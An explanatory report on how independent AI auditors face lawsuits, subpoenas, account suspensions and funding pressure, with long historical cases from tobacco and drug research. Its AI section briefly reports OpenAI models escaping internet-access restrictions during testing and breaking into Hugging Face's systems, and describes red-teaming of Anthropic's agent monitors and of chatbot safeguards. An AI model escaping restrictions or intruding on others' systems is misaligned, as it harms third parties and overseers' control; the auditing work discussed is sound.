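# Protecting independent AI auditors from legal and political retaliation

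## Who audits AI systems from outside, and how they can be punished

An independent auditor of artificial intelligence (AI) is anyone outside an AI developer who tests the developer's systems or practices and reports the results. Some auditors work in a company's offices under contract, while others work at universities and put questions to public chatbots. Governments run testing institutes, and campaign groups do research to support their demands. What auditors publish can drive customers away from a developer, attract regulators or give evidence to someone suing the developer. The developer or a government may respond by making the auditor's work harder, which is retaliation if it is done because of what the auditor studied or published. Where the motive is disputed, it is fair to say only that the auditor alleges retaliation.

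### Why developers' own tests are not enough

Developers test their own models, and unlike outsiders, they know how they trained them and can study versions the public never sees. But their tests can miss things even when everyone involved is honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives two reasons why internal testing does not settle whether a system is safe. First, a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose system, and close-knit teams tend to suppress their own doubts. Second, the developer has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether a model is safe enough to release and loses ground to competitors while it waits. Its safety staff therefore come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

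Courts have already had to decide how far to trust a developer's studies of its own product. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) follows the disputes over TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to let a defendant examine the program's source code, partly because published studies had already validated it. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies presented to it, and ordered access. The defence in that case could cite a similar program, FST, whose code had been released under an earlier court order. An audit of that code found an undocumented step that discarded weakly informative parts of the DNA evidence and overstated the likelihood of guilt. Even so, courts declined to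 order disclosure in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele disputes that Cen and colleagues collected.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, says that outsiders add scale, diversity and independence. Thousands of people are willing to look for faults in a popular model, far more than any company employs to do it. They come from places and professions that are uncommon among developers' staff, so they notice failures the staff would not think to look for. They also have no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. The report counts only people without such ties as third parties and classes hired testers separately.

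An auditor with an ordinary account is independent in this way but can examine only the finished product. In 2026 OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An auditor needs the developer's permission to examine models at that stage, and the developer can withdraw it.

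### Four kinds of auditor and what each depends on

Contracted evaluators work under an access agreement, which sets what they may see, for how long, and on what terms they may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit evaluator. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the outside groups that will work within the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive,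 Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive.

Evaluators depend on developers for more than contracts. Companies have also given METR free use of their models for its research, and METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). For now, the developer largely decides what evaluators assess, who does the assessment, who pays and what the public can read.

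Uninvited researchers test a public product without the developer's agreement. They need only an ordinary account, and Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators have no better access. Users must accept the product's terms of service, and those who break this contract can lose their accounts or be sued. Bommasani and colleagues report that AI companies' terms often prohibit safety research outright. Researchers are in a better position if they download a model that its developer has released for anyone to run, because nobody can switch off a copy on their own computer.

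A government testing institute has the strongest legal position in principle, because a legislature can give it authority to demand access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. But developers took part voluntarily, at least up to the end of 2025, so the institutes depended on their goodwill, much as METR does. The institutes also depend on funding from a government that may not like what they find. Some depend on other governments too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 joint test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, in which Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. No published document shows Kenya running a model itself.

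Advocacy groups publish research in support of a cause, such as child safety online. They rely on donations and usually test with ordinary accounts, as uninvited researchers do. Their commitments give a company a reason to question their results, though they do not make the measurements wrong. They also make the donor list an obvious thing to request in a legal dispute.

### The forms of pressure

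The most familiar way to punish an auditor is a suit for damages. Anyone who claims an injury can sue, but the plaintiff is usually the company whose product did badly in the audit. It can claim that the auditor broke its terms of service, published something false and damaging, or violated US statutes on computer access (the CFAA) or bypassing technical locks (Section 1201 of the DMCA). In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so an auditor who wins after two years has still paid for two years of defence. Much of that time is spent on discovery, the stage before trial in which each side demands documents from the other. Some states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let a judge end a weak suit against a critic early.

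A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a third-party subpoena goes to someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. In a US federal civil case, a lawyer for either side can issue one without asking a judge first. The recipient then has to comply, negotiate its scope, or ask a court to narrow or cancel it. Cen and colleagues note that people outside a lawsuit have stronger protection against forced disclosure than the parties do. The recipient still has to invoke that protection, which usually means hiring a lawyer. Even an auditor who defeats a subpoena entirely loses the legal fees and the weeks spent searching old email.

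Companies can also retaliate more quickly, without going to court. A developer can close an uninvited researcher's account immediately, or decline to renew a contracted evaluator's agreement. If the researcher appeals and gets the account back a month later, the model may have changed, and the unfinished measurements would no longer describe the version the public is using.

A contractual veto on publication binds only people who signed a contract. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that earlier arrangements required METR to submit certain reports to companies for approval. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave up that right for the 2026 report, but they could still redact their own non-public information, and each could leave the project without any announcement. Companies have real reasons to want some control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*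 (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before outsiders publish them. A fixed delay for repairs gives a company much less power than a right to refuse publication. Even if an evaluator persuades a company to reverse a refusal, the company may have replaced the model by the time the findings are published.

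Nearly all outside auditors can be pressured financially. Governments can cancel research grants, foundations can decline to renew them, and companies can stop providing free model access. Private donors don't have to explain their decisions. Even if a scientist wins back a cancelled grant on appeal or in court, the people it paid may have taken other jobs.

Governments can also punish auditors in two ways that private parties cannot: official investigations and immigration measures. Legislative committees, regulators and state attorneys general can investigate an auditor and demand documents. Even if they find no wrongdoing, the auditor still has to pay the legal bill, and the auditor's employer may have become nervous. A government can refuse or revoke a noncitizen's visa, or detain and deport the visa holder. US courts rarely review a consulate's refusal, and a person who wins an immigration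 case may have spent months unable to travel or work. Because the burden falls on one member of a research team, it can be hard for colleagues to share.

### An example: 5,000 prompts

Suppose two people with a small foundation grant want to know how often a public chatbot gives dangerous advice. One is a citizen and the other is on a work visa. They write 5,000 prompts, 500 on each of ten topics such as poisons, self-harm and home-made explosives. The chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 400 of them, or 8 percent, and they publish that figure.

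Outside auditors first take on legal risk when they sign up for a chatbot account. They accept terms that forbid attempts to get around the chatbot's safeguards, which is what they are about to do, and from then on the company has grounds for a contract claim. Once they start testing, an automated filter can't distinguish their long run of questions about explosives from anyone else's. If the company suspends the account after 3,000 prompts, they may have covered only six of their ten topics, and opening a second account to finish the audit makes their legal position worse.

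Before publishing, the auditors write to the company. It may thank them and ask for a month to fix the problems, or it may send a lawyer's letter. It can't veto the study, because the auditors never signed anything giving it that right. If they had accepted free access under a research agreement with an approval clause, the company could now hold the study back.

If the two researchers publish, the company could sue them for breach of its terms and perhaps for defamation. It would say that the 8 percent figure is misleading because they wrote their prompts to provoke failures, and ordinary users seldom ask such things. This is also a fair scientific criticism, since a failure rate of 8 percent on hostile prompts doesn't mean that 8 percent of conversations go wrong. The researchers can respond by releasing the prompts and transcripts, but that would give people who want the dangerous answers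 a list of prompts already shown to work.

Other pressures can arrive much later. If a family sues the company over advice the chatbot gave a relative, either side may subpoena the researchers' transcripts, their email and the foundation's letters. A legislator who thinks such studies are a cover for censorship may open an inquiry. The foundation may let the grant lapse because it wants to stay out of the news. A researcher's visa may also come up for renewal, which the government could refuse.

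### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Almost every step in that story has an innocent explanation. Lawyers subpoena people who hold relevant documents, and foundations change their priorities. To tell punishment from routine, it helps to know whether the company treated other accounts with similar traffic the same way, and whether a demand for documents goes well beyond what the lawsuit needs. Internal messages can settle the question, though outsiders seldom see them. Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company often first learns from the publication that someone has broken its terms.

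Studies that never happened are even harder to count. A chilling effect occurs when people abandon or soften their work out of fear, although nobody has targeted them. A researcher who reads about someone else's lawsuit and picks another topic leaves no record of the change. Adan and colleagues cite earlier scholarship which holds that researchers who rely on companies' computing and models feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. In a rare piece of direct testimony, METR acknowledges that its working relationships with companies affected its judgment calls and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim. By METR's account, however, those claims were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and a careful editor might have cut them anyway. The cases that become public probably overrepresent auditors who had lawyers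 and were willing to talk.

A responsible company should also enforce its rules against testers in some cases. Brundage and colleagues point out that criminals and state actors already misuse AI systems. A developer that let any account ask 5,000 times for poison recipes would deserve criticism. Proposed legal safe harbors are meant to separate honest testers from other users by rules that both sides know beforehand. Without such rules, outsiders have to judge from the circumstances whether a suspension was retaliation. A suspension during a burst of dangerous prompts probably came from a filter working as intended. That explanation is less plausible when the suspension comes a week after the tester publishes, on an account that has been idle for a month.

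## Tobacco companies and the scientists who studied smoking

In the 1980s and 1990s, American cigarette makers faced lawsuits across the country, and some of the strongest evidence against them came from university scientists who had no part in the suits. The companies' lawyers sought the scientists' files and, in one case, targeted a university library. Court opinions and the researchers' accounts record these disputes in enough detail to compare what the companies wanted with their stated reasons.

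### Irving Selikoff's data on asbestos workers

The leading court decision is *Mount Sinai School of Medicine v. American Tobacco Company* (1989), also known as *In re American Tobacco Co.*, from the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. It concerned Irving Selikoff, a professor at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York. He and colleagues at the American Cancer Society had gathered the smoking habits, asbestos exposure, medical histories and causes of death of about 11,000 asbestos workers, and had promised the workers confidentiality. Earlier studies had linked smoking and asbestos separately to cancer. In articles published in 1979 and 1980, Selikoff's team reported that the two together multiplied the risk rather than adding to it.

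Families of people who had died of lung cancer were suing tobacco companies, and their expert witnesses were likely to cite those articles. In 1986 R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel cigarettes, subpoenaed Mount Sinai and the Cancer Society for the data behind the articles, for use in a California case. Neither institution was a party to the case, and nobody expected to call Selikoff as a witness. Reynolds did not have to claim that Selikoff had made a mistake, because a subpoena only has to cover material that may bear on the lawsuit. The company asked for questionnaires, autopsy reports, death certificates and computer tapes, in as raw a form as possible.

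A New York state judge cancelled these subpoenas in 1987. Reynolds had offered to pay reasonable expenses, but the judge found that the scientists themselves would have to spend over a thousand hours removing details that identified the workers. The scientists were also still using the records for new research. The judge gave academic freedom as one reason for the decision but did not treat it as an absolute right.

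Soon afterwards Reynolds, American Tobacco and Philip Morris tried again, through federal cases in Louisiana and Pennsylvania. This time they asked mainly for the computer tapes, limited to the years the two articles covered, with the code books and blank forms needed to read them. A federal judge ordered Mount Sinai and the Cancer Society to comply. The two institutions could not appeal until they had disobeyed the order and the judge had held them in contempt. The judge set a penalty of $500 a day but suspended it during the appeal.

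The Second Circuit agreed that a company accused of causing a death has a strong claim to check the evidence against it. Selikoff was the leading authority in his field, and plaintiffs' experts would rely on his findings. The judges thought it would take the companies far too long to run their own study, and that examining Selikoff's data was the most direct way to test his findings. They gave little weight to the scientists' lost time, since almost anyone with a job could make the same complaint, and assistants could do much of the redacting at the companies' expense. The court said scientists have a real interest in publishing before others see their data, but these articles had been in print for years.

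Mount Sinai could remove the workers' names, street addresses, towns, employers, social security numbers and union registration numbers from the tapes. It had to leave in each worker's county, information about union locals, and exact dates of birth and death. The judges conceded that the companies might be able to identify some of the workers, but relied on an order that forbade anyone with access to try and required each new recipient to sign an agreement to obey it. The order protects the workers only as long as everyone who holds the tapes obeys it.

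The court was more troubled by repeated demands for the same data. Lawyers for Mount Sinai and the Cancer Society said that litigants in various lawsuits had about 40 subpoenas outstanding for it. The judges suggested a central repository that every litigant could use, and left open the possibility that repeated demands might one day become too burdensome. They had no such plan to impose in the case before them, so the institutions still had to deal with the other subpoenas.

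Selikoff's data had less protection than his private papers later received. In 2010, after his death, a New York judge denied the flooring company Kentile Floors access to his personal correspondence and memoranda, according to *Protecting the privacy of scientists physicians*, by the law firm Gordon Rees.

### Paul Fischer and Joe Camel

Paul Fischer, a family doctor and professor at the Medical College of Georgia, studied whether very young children noticed cigarette advertising. He and his colleagues had 229 children aged three to six match brand logos to pictures of products. Fischer (1996) recalls in *Science and Subpoenas* that nearly all the six-year-olds recognised "Old Joe", the cartoon camel in Reynolds's advertisements, about as many as recognised the Disney Channel logo.

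The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) published the study in December 1991 with two others on the same campaign. Fischer's team had not measured smoking, and a child who recognises a cartoon camel doesn't necessarily want a cigarette. One of the companion studies, led by Joseph DiFranza, made the more damaging claim that Camel's share of the youth market had risen from 0.5 percent to 32.8 percent after the campaign.

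Reynolds's chief executive told *USA Today* in March 1992 that the studies had serious flaws and that the scientists were biased. According to Fischer, the executive also got basic facts wrong, giving the sample as 23 children and describing phone calls to parents that never took place. The trade magazine *Advertising Age*, which had doubted the findings at first, commissioned its own research and concluded that the campaign was very effective at reaching children. Fischer estimates that Reynolds could have repeated his study in several weeks for a few thousand dollars. If so, the most influential argument against Selikoff, that nobody could reproduce the work in time, hardly applied to Fischer.

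Later that month Reynolds subpoenaed Fischer in a California lawsuit. The plaintiff, Janet Mangini, complained that Reynolds had put the camel on promotional goods such as caps and T-shirts without the required health warnings. Reynolds wanted the names and telephone numbers of the children, although Fischer had signed a confidentiality agreement with each parent. It also wanted every draft, note and videotape, all correspondence about the research, and details of the interviewers and funders. A company spokeswoman said Reynolds meant to contact the participants because some scientists had reported research they never did. That does happen, but checking for it doesn't require telephoning families. Fischer suggests that an independent panel of scientists could check the records without revealing anyone's identity.

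The Medical College of Georgia refused to give Fischer legal help, so he hired his own lawyer. A local judge blocked the subpoena in April 1992, and the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld that decision in *R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. Fischer* (1993). Reynolds argued that Mangini might call a witness who might rely on Fischer's findings. The judges answered that her claim was about missing warnings and did not depend on whether the camel influenced children, so Fischer's data were irrelevant to the case. The court therefore did not rule on Reynolds's remaining arguments, and it did not base its opinion on the promise to the parents. Fischer might well have lost if Mangini had accused Reynolds of advertising to children.

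Fischer's victory lasted about a month. The college belonged to the state, and its official lawyer was Georgia's attorney general, Michael Bowers. Bowers thought Fischer's files were public records under the Georgia Open Records Act, a law meant to let citizens see official documents. One of the college's own lawyers had written to Bowers's office that Fischer's fear of harassment was well founded, but Bowers's view prevailed. Reynolds hadn't asked for the files under that law, and its lawyers had told the appeals court they did not think the law applied, since no state money had paid for the study.

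Two weeks after the appeal, another college lawyer explained the college's position to a local newspaper. A week later Reynolds requested the files under the Open Records Act, which meant Fischer could no longer rely on the argument that they had nothing to do with Mangini's lawsuit. He had 48 hours to hand over everything except the children's names. According to Fischer, the college's lawyer said the college would suspend him if he refused, and its president said the attorney general would have him arrested.

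Fischer deposited the files with a court, which temporarily blocked their release. Reynolds then joined the case alongside the college and the attorney general. Fischer resigned in December 1993 and went into private practice. In July 1994 a judge released the records, and Reynolds's lawyer collected them before Fischer heard of the decision, so he had nothing left to appeal. The released records omitted the children's names because Georgia had changed the law in 1993 to exempt research participants.

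The college also loosened its own confidentiality rules. A federal office that protects research subjects complained that the college had broken its agreement with the US health department by seeking to release the names. The college replied that the study had received no federal money. The college and the department later signed a new agreement that applied the federal confidentiality rules only to federally funded research.

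DiFranza received a similar subpoena and complied. Reynolds found in DiFranza's papers a letter to a colleague about a project that might produce "a couple of smoking guns" for the national media, and gave the letter to the press as proof of bias. The letter shows that DiFranza hoped for a particular result, but not that he miscounted anybody. A paid consultant to Reynolds also accused both researchers of fraud in letters to their universities. The Medical College of Georgia took no action, but the University of Massachusetts put DiFranza through misconduct hearings before clearing him.

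No court found that Reynolds had subpoenaed either man as punishment. Fischer points to a memo in which a Reynolds lawyer said that the company won cases by "making the other son of a bitch spend all his" money. The memo was about lawyers for people suing Reynolds, so it is evidence that the company was willing to win by running up its opponents' costs, but not that it planned to do this to scientists. The breadth of the demand is better evidence, because a company checking a test of logo recognition had little use for the names of Fischer's funders or the drafts of his study design, whereas a company looking for embarrassing remarks would want all of it.

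### The Brown & Williamson papers

In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a box of 4,000 pages of internal documents belonging to the tobacco company Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco. The sender gave only the name "Mr Butts", after a cartoon cigarette. Glantz (1996) writes in *Stubbing out the truth* that the documents showed the companies had known since at least the early 1960s that nicotine was addictive and that smoking probably caused cancer.

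Brown & Williamson first guessed wrong about who had the documents. It subpoenaed Richard Daynard, a Boston law professor who specialised in tobacco lawsuits, and he fought the demand for several months before a court threw it out. Glantz meanwhile let visitors read the papers, and moved them to the university library mainly because his office was too small. When the company learned in January 1995 where they were, its lawyers demanded that the library return them, close them to the public and name everyone who had looked at them. *The Cigarette Papers* (Weiner, 1996), an article in *The Nation* with the same title as Glantz's book about the documents, reports that private investigators watched the reading room and refused to leave when librarians asked them to.

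When the university refused, Brown & Williamson sued. It said a former paralegal at one of its law firms had stolen the papers, and asked the court to order them returned or at least kept from the public. A judge closed the collection temporarily in February. In May the same court declined to issue a permanent order, and the appeals court refused to keep the documents closed in the meantime. In late June the California Supreme Court also refused, and the library put the papers on the internet.

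Brown & Williamson's theft argument was weak because the company still had its originals. The university held copies, so the company was in effect asking a court to suppress information, and American courts rarely block publication in advance. The university's lawyer, Christopher Patti, told Weiner that the university's position became much clearer once the library was preparing to publish. If the box had stayed on Glantz's floor, the company could have presented the case as a property dispute.

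Weiner calls the outcome a decisive victory for free speech, which goes a little too far. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *School wins right to display controversial tobacco documents* (1995) notes that the state's highest court gave no reasons and did not decide the merits of the appeal. Brown & Williamson's spokesman also made a serious complaint, that the decision invited people to steal documents and "launder them" through a library, and Weiner found that hard to dispute. Companies do need some way to keep their confidential papers private, but that was a poor reason to make a library identify its readers.

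The company frightened publishers it never sued. More than 30 commercial publishers and several academic ones turned down the book by Glantz and his colleagues. Some editors told Weiner that they simply did not expect it to sell. An editor at the New Press said that ten lawyers in a row had warned her to expect a lawsuit, whether or not there were grounds for one, and that the cost would put the press out of business before it could win. The University of California Press finally took the book, partly because the university's lawyers had shown that they would defend it.

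The collection kept growing after Brown & Williamson tried to close it. Settlements between the states and the tobacco industry in 1998 forced companies to make millions more documents public, as the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation documents* explains. By May 2025 the library held over 24 million documents from several industries, according to Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*.

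### The attempt to end Glantz's grant

A National Cancer Institute grant had paid for some of Glantz's work on the documents and for a study of whether state legislators who took tobacco money voted with the industry. In the summer of 1995, about a week after *JAMA* devoted almost a whole issue to the documents, the House Appropriations Committee announced in *House Report 104-209* that it would provide no more money for the grant. The committee said it was "not rendering judgment on the merits" of the proposal, but objected that a study of campaign contributions did not belong in a cancer budget, especially when nearly three-quarters of approved projects went without funding.

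Weiner blames the tobacco industry. He reports that the committee's staff director had been a Philip Morris lobbyist, and that a smokers' group founded by Philip Morris claimed credit for a newspaper advertisement attacking the grant. But the advertisement appeared in March and the subcommittee's chairman, John Porter, publicly criticised the grant in April, so the *JAMA* articles in July cannot have started the campaign. Porter's spokesman denied any industry influence and said Porter had heard about the study from the *Washington Times*. Porter was also one of the institute's most reliable supporters in Congress.

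The industry's part in the decision therefore remains an allegation. But the committee openly gave the subject of the research as its reason, and it singled out one grant that had already passed scientific review. Elsewhere in its report, the committee praised the government's health research agency for choosing projects on scientific grounds and promised not to interfere.

Glantz's supporters campaigned for him, and the Senate never adopted the House committee's language. Under a compromise described in The Cancer Letter's *ACS Picks Up Study Of Tobacco Industry Influence On Voting* (1996), the institute kept funding most of a grant worth about $200,000 a year but stopped paying for the voting study, on which Glantz had planned to spend about $13,000. The American Cancer Society gave that study nearly $75,000, enough to add three states to the original six. Glantz ended up with more money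 than before, though he admitted that splitting off the study meant bowing to political pressure. He had national allies and a charity willing to step in, which few researchers could count on.

### What the employer decides

Fischer and Glantz both worked for state universities. Glantz's university paid lawyers to defend the library, while Fischer's withheld legal help and then joined the company in seeking his files. Fischer had the better legal argument in his first case and won, but he had to pay his own lawyer. Winning wasn't enough to protect his records, because his employer also had a claim to them.

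The University of California had to defend Glantz again when a group called Californians for Scientific Integrity sued over his research on smoking bans in restaurants and his campaigning against tobacco. California Healthline's *Appeals Court Ruling Affirms UCSF Anti-Smoking Advocacy* describes the group as an ally of the tobacco industry. A judge dismissed the suit in 1998, but the appeal continued until July 2000 (Ravven, 2000, *Appeals court rejects challenge to UCSF tobacco research*).

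Universities also responded in different ways when tobacco companies' lawyers sent them broad subpoenas in the early 2000s. Harvard refused to hand over half a century of research records, according to Mosteller's *Harvard Refuses Tobacco Subpoena*. The University of California negotiated over a subpoena that covered all research on tobacco or smoking, in more than 40 forms, including diaries and tape recordings. Patti told the Daily Bruin (2002) that collecting everything would be virtually impossible. North Carolina State University complied, even after a request for a few studies grew into a request for all of them. A university official told The Daily Tar Heel (2002) that most of the documents were already public and that she saw no real threat to academic freedom. A Philip Morris spokesman called the requests "narrowly tailored".

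## Drug makers, publication contracts and libel suits

In the winter of 1995, UCSF refused to give up the Brown & Williamson papers. That same winter, its lawyers told Betty Dong, a pharmacist on its faculty, that they would not defend her if she published a study of thyroid pills. Unlike Glantz, who had promised the tobacco company nothing, Dong had signed a contract that let a drug maker decide whether she could publish her results.

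Drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products, so they can set by contract, before a study starts, who controls the results. If a critic has signed no contract, a company can sue for libel, the publication of a false statement that damages a reputation. In the United States, contracts have given companies much more control than libel suits have.

### Betty Dong's comparison of thyroid pills

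Levothyroxine replaces the hormone that an underactive thyroid fails to make. In the 1980s one brand, Synthroid, dominated the American market, helped by a claim from its maker, Flint Laboratories, that rival pills were not equivalent. In 1987 Flint asked Dong to test that claim. Both sides expected the results to support it, since Dong had recently published a letter favouring Synthroid. The contract she signed in May 1988 said that her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent".

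Dong thought the clause was routine, according to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997). Drummond Rennie was an editor at *JAMA*, which later accepted Dong's paper. The university prohibited such clauses but did not require a central office to check these contracts until 1993. A university lawyer read the contract after Dong had signed it and told her it would not stop publication. The lawyer also said the university would defend her, according to *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*, by two doctors at the consumer group Public Citizen.

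About two dozen patients took Synthroid and three other preparations in random order, each for at least six weeks. The researchers did not know which preparation a patient was taking. They measured how much hormone reached the blood and how quickly, and found that patients absorbed the four preparations similarly enough to count as bioequivalent under the general standard of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Dong's team estimated that replacing Synthroid with the cheaper pills could save $356 million a year.

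Dong sent the results to the company, by then owned by Boots, at the end of 1990. Boots's staff had visited about three times a year while the study ran and had agreed to its statistical methods. They now raised scores of objections and complained to the chancellor and every vice chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor problems. UCSF asked Boots to specify its allegations of unethical conduct so that the university could investigate them, but Boots did not reply.

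*JAMA* scheduled the paper for 25 January 1995. On 13 January Dong withdrew it, because a new university lawyer had decided the contract overrode her right to publish. UCSF knew another company was about to buy Boots's drug business and feared a large claim for damages. The senior author said Boots had twice threatened to sue if sales suffered, which Boots denied. In March the German company BASF bought the business for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll.

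Rennie thinks the university should have immediately defended Dong's right to publish, and doubts that Boots would have sued if the university had done so. He adds that the university could have asked a judge to rule on the veto clause before anyone published. Boots had knowingly hired a university researcher, whose job included publishing, so a court might have found the clause unreasonable. Dong's group feared a long case and still expected to defend itself alone if Boots sued afterwards. No court ever decided whether the clause was enforceable.

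The contract also kept the researchers from defending themselves. In 1995, Boots employees published a 16-page reanalysis of Dong's data without crediting her team, in a journal where the lead author was an associate editor. They concluded that the pills were not therapeutically equivalent. The American Thyroid Association, which received more than 60 percent of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, debated a motion to ask the company to release the original paper. Dong's senior co-author stayed away, partly because the contract prohibited him from discussing the paper. The motion narrowly failed.

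Knoll's president told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had "stopped a flawed study" that would have endangered millions of patients. The company's scientific argument was that patients may still make some thyroid hormone of their own, which a blood test measures together with the hormone from the pill. When the company's reanalysis subtracted each patient's starting level, differences between the brands appeared. Dong's team thought the correction inappropriate, partly because it produced negative hormone levels. The FDA later adopted a baseline correction for levothyroxine studies, so the company's objection was not frivolous. *Thyroid Hormone Replacement in Patients Following Thyroidectomy for Thyroid Cancer*, a later medical review, notes that professional societies still criticise the FDA's method and that the American Thyroid Association advises against switching brands. The dispute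 over method was a reason to publish both analyses, but for almost two years doctors could read only the company's.

Press coverage and a regulator eventually got the paper published. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996. That November, the FDA found that Knoll had broken the law by promoting Synthroid with a two-day study of healthy volunteers while withholding Dong's longer study of patients. Knoll then agreed not to block publication, and *JAMA* printed the paper in April 1997, more than six years after Dong had finished it. Within months, Knoll reached a tentative settlement with people suing over the suppressed research, the Daily Bruin (1997) reported.

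### Nancy Olivieri's warnings to patients

Dong's dispute was mainly about money, since nobody suggested that Synthroid was dangerous, but Nancy Olivieri's was about patients' safety. Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, treated thalassemia, an inherited disease that requires regular transfusions. Iron from the transfusions builds up in the body and damages the organs. The standard drug for removing the iron was burdensome to take, and she hoped a newer drug, deferiprone, would replace it.

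In April 1993 she and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract with the Canadian drug maker Apotex for a randomized trial comparing the two drugs. The contract gave Apotex control over the release of trial data until a year after the trial ended, which University of Toronto policy allowed. Apotex also supported an older, long-term study of deferiprone under a contract with no confidentiality clause.

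Early in 1996 Olivieri saw in the long-term study that the drug was losing its effect. Apotex disagreed, but the hospital's research ethics board accepted that she had to tell the patients. On 24 May Apotex abruptly ended both trials and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else about the risk. In February 1997 she found signs that the drug might worsen liver scarring, a second and potentially more serious risk. She told her patients and the regulators despite further warnings from Apotex.

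In October 2001, an independent inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) found that Apotex should not have tried to stop Olivieri, and that the hospital and the university had failed to give her effective support. Apotex said that the two sides simply had a scientific disagreement and it could not allow patients to receive wrong information. The inquiry answered that Olivieri did not have to be right, because an investigator with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk must disclose it. Patients who don't know about a suspected risk cannot give informed consent to stay in the trial.

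The committee also said that Olivieri and Koren should have refused the clause. The university had told the public that its policy would not have permitted such a restriction, but the committee found that this was untrue.

CAUT had intervened on Olivieri's side in 1999, so it was not a neutral sponsor. An earlier review set up by the hospital had faulted her for not reporting the second risk to the ethics board. But the 2001 committee had hundreds of original documents, including many that the earlier reviewer never saw. They showed that the trials had already ended by then, so she had no duty to report to that board. The earlier reviewer had also trusted testimony from Koren, who was sending journalists and colleagues anonymous letters disparaging Olivieri and her supporters. Koren admitted writing them only after DNA evidence identified him. Thompson, Baird and Downie's *Supplement to the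 Report of the Committee of Inquiry* discusses later decisions by three other bodies and Olivieri's exoneration.

A doctors' mutual-defence association paid Olivieri's lawyers for the first two years. Their job was to keep her from being sued, not to help her publish, and the inquiry found that the warnings sometimes held her back. Meanwhile, the university was discussing a donation from Apotex. In 1998 the company agreed in principle to give $20 million to the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals, but the two sides suspended the talks when the dispute became public. The university's president later lobbied the prime minister over drug patents at Apotex's request, and apologized for doing so.

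In January 1999 the hospital removed Olivieri as director of her programme. That decision is hard to attribute to Apotex alone, because she and the administrators had been fighting over resources since before the company ended the trials. An agreement later that month restored her authority and promised financial help if Apotex sued her. By 2001 she had sued Apotex for libel over its officers' public statements, and the company had countersued.

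European regulators gave deferiprone a restricted licence in 1999, and the FDA approved it in 2011 for people whose existing treatment was inadequate. A drug can help some patients and still carry a risk that all of them should be told about.

### James Kahn and the Immune Response Corporation

UCSF behaved very differently the next time a sponsor tried to stop one of its researchers. James Kahn led a trial of Remune, a treatment made from inactivated HIV and meant to strengthen patients' immune response. The trial enrolled 2,527 people at 77 medical centres, and half of them received a placebo. An independent monitoring board found no benefit and saw little chance of one emerging, so the investigators stopped the trial in May 1999, five months early.

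The sponsor, the Immune Response Corporation, held the final data. According to UCSF (2000), the company would release them only if the researchers added analyses it specified and gave it authority to approve every publication. Kahn's team refused and wrote the paper from the interim data, which they estimated included 95 percent of the confirmed cases of disease progression. *JAMA* published the paper in November 2000.

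Immune Response took Kahn and the university to arbitration, as their agreement required, and demanded $7 million to $10 million. The university counterclaimed that its agreements gave it the right to publish and that the company was wrongly withholding the data. The company objected to the omission of an analysis of 250 patients that, it said, showed less virus in the blood and a stronger immune response. Wiggin and Dana's *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001), a law firm's account, reports that the company considered the omission scientific misconduct, while Kahn considered the analysis misleading.

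Searching small subgroups of patients for a favorable result is a well-known way to make a failed trial look successful, since some subgroup will do better by luck. Immune Response could reply that it had chosen this subgroup in advance. But the paper did address those patients and found no significant difference between Remune and placebo, as BioCentury's *Immune Response, University of California infectious diseases news* notes. Even a real effect on the virus would not have changed the main result that Remune did not slow the disease.

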